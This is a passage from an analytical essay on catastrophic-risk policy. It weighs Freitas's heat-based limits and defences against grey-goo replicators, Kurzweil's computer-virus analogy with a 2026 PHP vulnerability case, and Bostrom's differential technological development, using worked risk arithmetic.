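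The second limit is heat. Freitas assumed that the machines would release about 100 megajoules for every kilogram they processed, or 5 × 10²³ joules for the whole biosphere. Releasing all that in two hours would burn the biomass they were consuming, so they would have to work more slowly. The Earth would still warm until it radiated the extra heat into space. By Freitas's formula, about 10¹⁶ watts of extra heat, or 6 percent of the sunlight he assumed the surface absorbs, would warm the planet by about 4°C. At that rate the machines would need about 20 months to process the biosphere.

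Freitas chose 4°C because he thought it was near the smallest change that climate monitoring would immediately detect. An attacker could try to stay below that threshold. By the same formula, replicators that warmed the Earth by only 0.4°C would need about 16 years to consume the biosphere, at about 6 percent a year. Freitas thought natural regrowth might replace between 0.4 and 10 percent a year, so such a slow attack might fail.

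The warning time depends heavily on how much heat the machines waste. Drexler thought molecular manufacturing might, in theory, release as little as 0.1 megajoules of heat per kilogram, though nobody had a design that could do this. The table applies Freitas's formula to more efficient machines.

| Heat released per kilogram | Time to finish if the Earth warms by 4°C |
|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 20 months |
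| 10 megajoules | 2 months |
| 1 megajoule | 6 days |
| 0.1 megajoules | 14 hours |

Freitas had good reason to expect wasteful machines, since a replicator that could digest every kind of living matter would need very complicated chemistry. But he may have overestimated the heat that even wasteful machines would produce. Drexler's figure was 100 megajoules per kilogram of finished product, but Freitas applied it to all the living matter consumed, less than a quarter of which would become machines. Counting only the finished machines would reduce the 20 months to about five.

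A malicious attacker might also give less warning, because destroying life takes far fewer machines than converting it all into replicators. Freitas imagined replicators that would multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and attack. He calculated that machines with only 0.06 percent of a person's mass could kill that person in one second.

### The defences Freitas relied on

Freitas concluded that defenders could stop every scenario he examined if they were watching and had prepared. He wanted infrared satellites to look for hot spots, and a long-term research programme on countermeasures. Later, tiny robots would sample the land, sea and air for replicators that were too few or too slow to show up as heat. Defenders would also stockpile robots that could disable replicators but, ideally, could not copy themselves.

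He thought defenders would have the advantage while the attacking machines were still multiplying. Defenders could build up overwhelming numbers beforehand, their robots would not have to reproduce and hide at the same time, and wrecking a complicated machine is easier than building one. Once the attackers switched from multiplying to destroying, only the numbers built up beforehand would still fully help.

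Freitas's most detailed example shows how much preparation he meant. In it, replicators float in the air, powered by sunlight and feeding on carbon dioxide. A single one could multiply enough to block 1 percent of sunlight in a little under two days, and nearly all of it about three and a half hours later. Freitas proposed to respond from a million sites, roughly one per town. Each would launch 88 kg of robots carrying extremely fine nets, and together the robots would filter the whole atmosphere in about a day. Although that is much longer than three and a half hours, Freitas expected the defenders to catch up, because the replicators would by then be competing for sunlight and could no longer multiply exponentially.

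Reynolds could take some support from Freitas's example, because the defenders in it would need nanotechnology about as advanced as the attackers'. A ban on the whole field would leave law-abiding countries without these defences if an outlaw developed the technology. The example also supports Joy's worry about timing, because a million sites would have to be ready before the first attack.

Joy also worried that a shield might attack the biosphere. The damage would depend on what kind of mistakes its robots made. Freitas considered having about 10²¹ robots inspect nearly every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. If each inspection had a one in a trillion chance of destroying a healthy cell, the robots would destroy about 300 trillion cells a year, about as many as in a few human bodies, spread over the whole planet. But if a design error made every robot mistake the same crop for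 an enemy, the damage could be enormous, though robots that cannot copy themselves would be easier to stop.

Freitas's moratorium on free-living replicators would still allow people to simulate attacks and develop defensive machines that do not reproduce. It would slow defence only by preventing tests against real replicators. His calculation therefore supports a narrow ban better than a ban on the whole field or no ban at all. It relies on detecting replicators by the heat they give off, so it offers little help against an engineered germ, whose spread would not noticeably heat the planet.

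### Kurzweil's computer viruses

Kurzweil pointed out that people already live with a self-replicating technology, the computer virus. When viruses first appeared, some people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they spread through. Kurzweil argued in 2000 that the "immune system" of defences against them had been largely effective. He put the damage at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit from computers and networks, but did not explain how he had worked this out.

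He also answered the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He argued that because they are not usually deadly, more people are willing to write them and defenders can be more relaxed. He expected a far more intense response to a replicator that could kill on a large scale. This is plausible, but an intense response may still be slow. Programmers can copy a finished repair to millions of computers within hours, and a company can disconnect an infected machine and restore its files from a backup, but doctors cannot do the same for patients. A low average loss is also poor evidence about a danger that might cause nearly all its harm in one event.

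A recent software emergency is a harder test of Kurzweil's argument. In October 2026, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run malicious code on a server without logging in. According to reports collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, and some websites went offline as a precaution.

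In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) reported attempted attacks from 17 October, four days before the repairs, and mass activity soon after them. Publishing a repair can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Even so, in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, Fadilpašić (2026) described "limited success" among the attackers. On 28 October, however, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attacks in four countries had compromised 24 firewalls and led to a breach of a network linked to the American government. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the emergency had been real or the industry had overreacted.

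The web's survival mostly supports Kurzweil, since attackers had a way into a large part of it. But defenders relied on advantages specific to software, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. A defence that works only for those who adopt it would be much less reassuring against a plague, because people without it could spread the disease.

The PHP case also shows when restraint weakens defence. The flaws existed before anyone used AI to look for them, so a ban on looking would have left them for an attacker to find. Mirror bacteria, by contrast, will not exist unless somebody makes them. Research on existing weaknesses is therefore much easier to justify as defence than research that creates a new threat. Experiments that make a natural virus more transmissible are harder to classify, because the same strain might have evolved anyway.

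### Slowing attack and speeding up defence

In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed a policy that takes both Joy's and Reynolds's worries into account. He called it differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the pace of progress. For example, a government might discourage work on free-living replicators while paying for detectors and defensive robots.

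Suppose there is a 2 percent risk of catastrophe in each year that attack is possible and a good defence is not. The total risk over n such years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10 percent over five years, 18 percent over ten and 33 percent over twenty. A ban that delays both attack and defence changes the length of this period by the difference between the two delays. The dates below are invented.

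| Policy | Attack possible | Defence ready | Gap | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 years | 18% |
| Ban that mostly slows attackers | Year 18 | Year 23 | 5 years | 10% |
| Ban that mostly slows defenders | Year 12 | Year 32 | 20 years | 33% |

A ban is most likely to shorten the gap if defenders don't need the forbidden technology. Better ventilation and stocks of protective masks would help against many engineered germs, and neither requires anyone to create the germs. A ban is most likely to lengthen the gap if the means of attack already exist, because then it can delay only the defence. It also lengthens the gap if law-abiding researchers stop while a secret programme continues. Reynolds had this last case in mind, and it is a serious objection to bans that nobody can verify.

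But Reynolds considered only the length of the window, and a ban can also reduce the danger in each year. If a ban left so few people able to attack that the yearly risk fell from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the total risk over a twenty-year window would be about 10 percent, compared with 18 percent over ten years without a ban. In this example, the longer window is safer if the ban cuts the yearly risk to less than about 1 percent. The ban might not reduce the risk that much if the few who continued were the most dangerous people.

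Governments would also have to know in advance which technologies favour defence, a question Merkle could not answer. They may not need to judge a whole field, though. Freitas could tell that a net that cannot reproduce is safer to develop than a replicator, even though he could not test either. The choice is harder when attackers and defenders need the same knowledge, as they often do in virology.

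Some attacks may never have a good defence. A ban that only postponed such a technology for ten years would give people ten safer years, but the risk would begin when the ban ended. A 2 percent yearly risk compounds to about 87 percent over a century. Relinquishment would therefore have to last indefinitely, or at least until someone found a defence that nobody can yet foresee.
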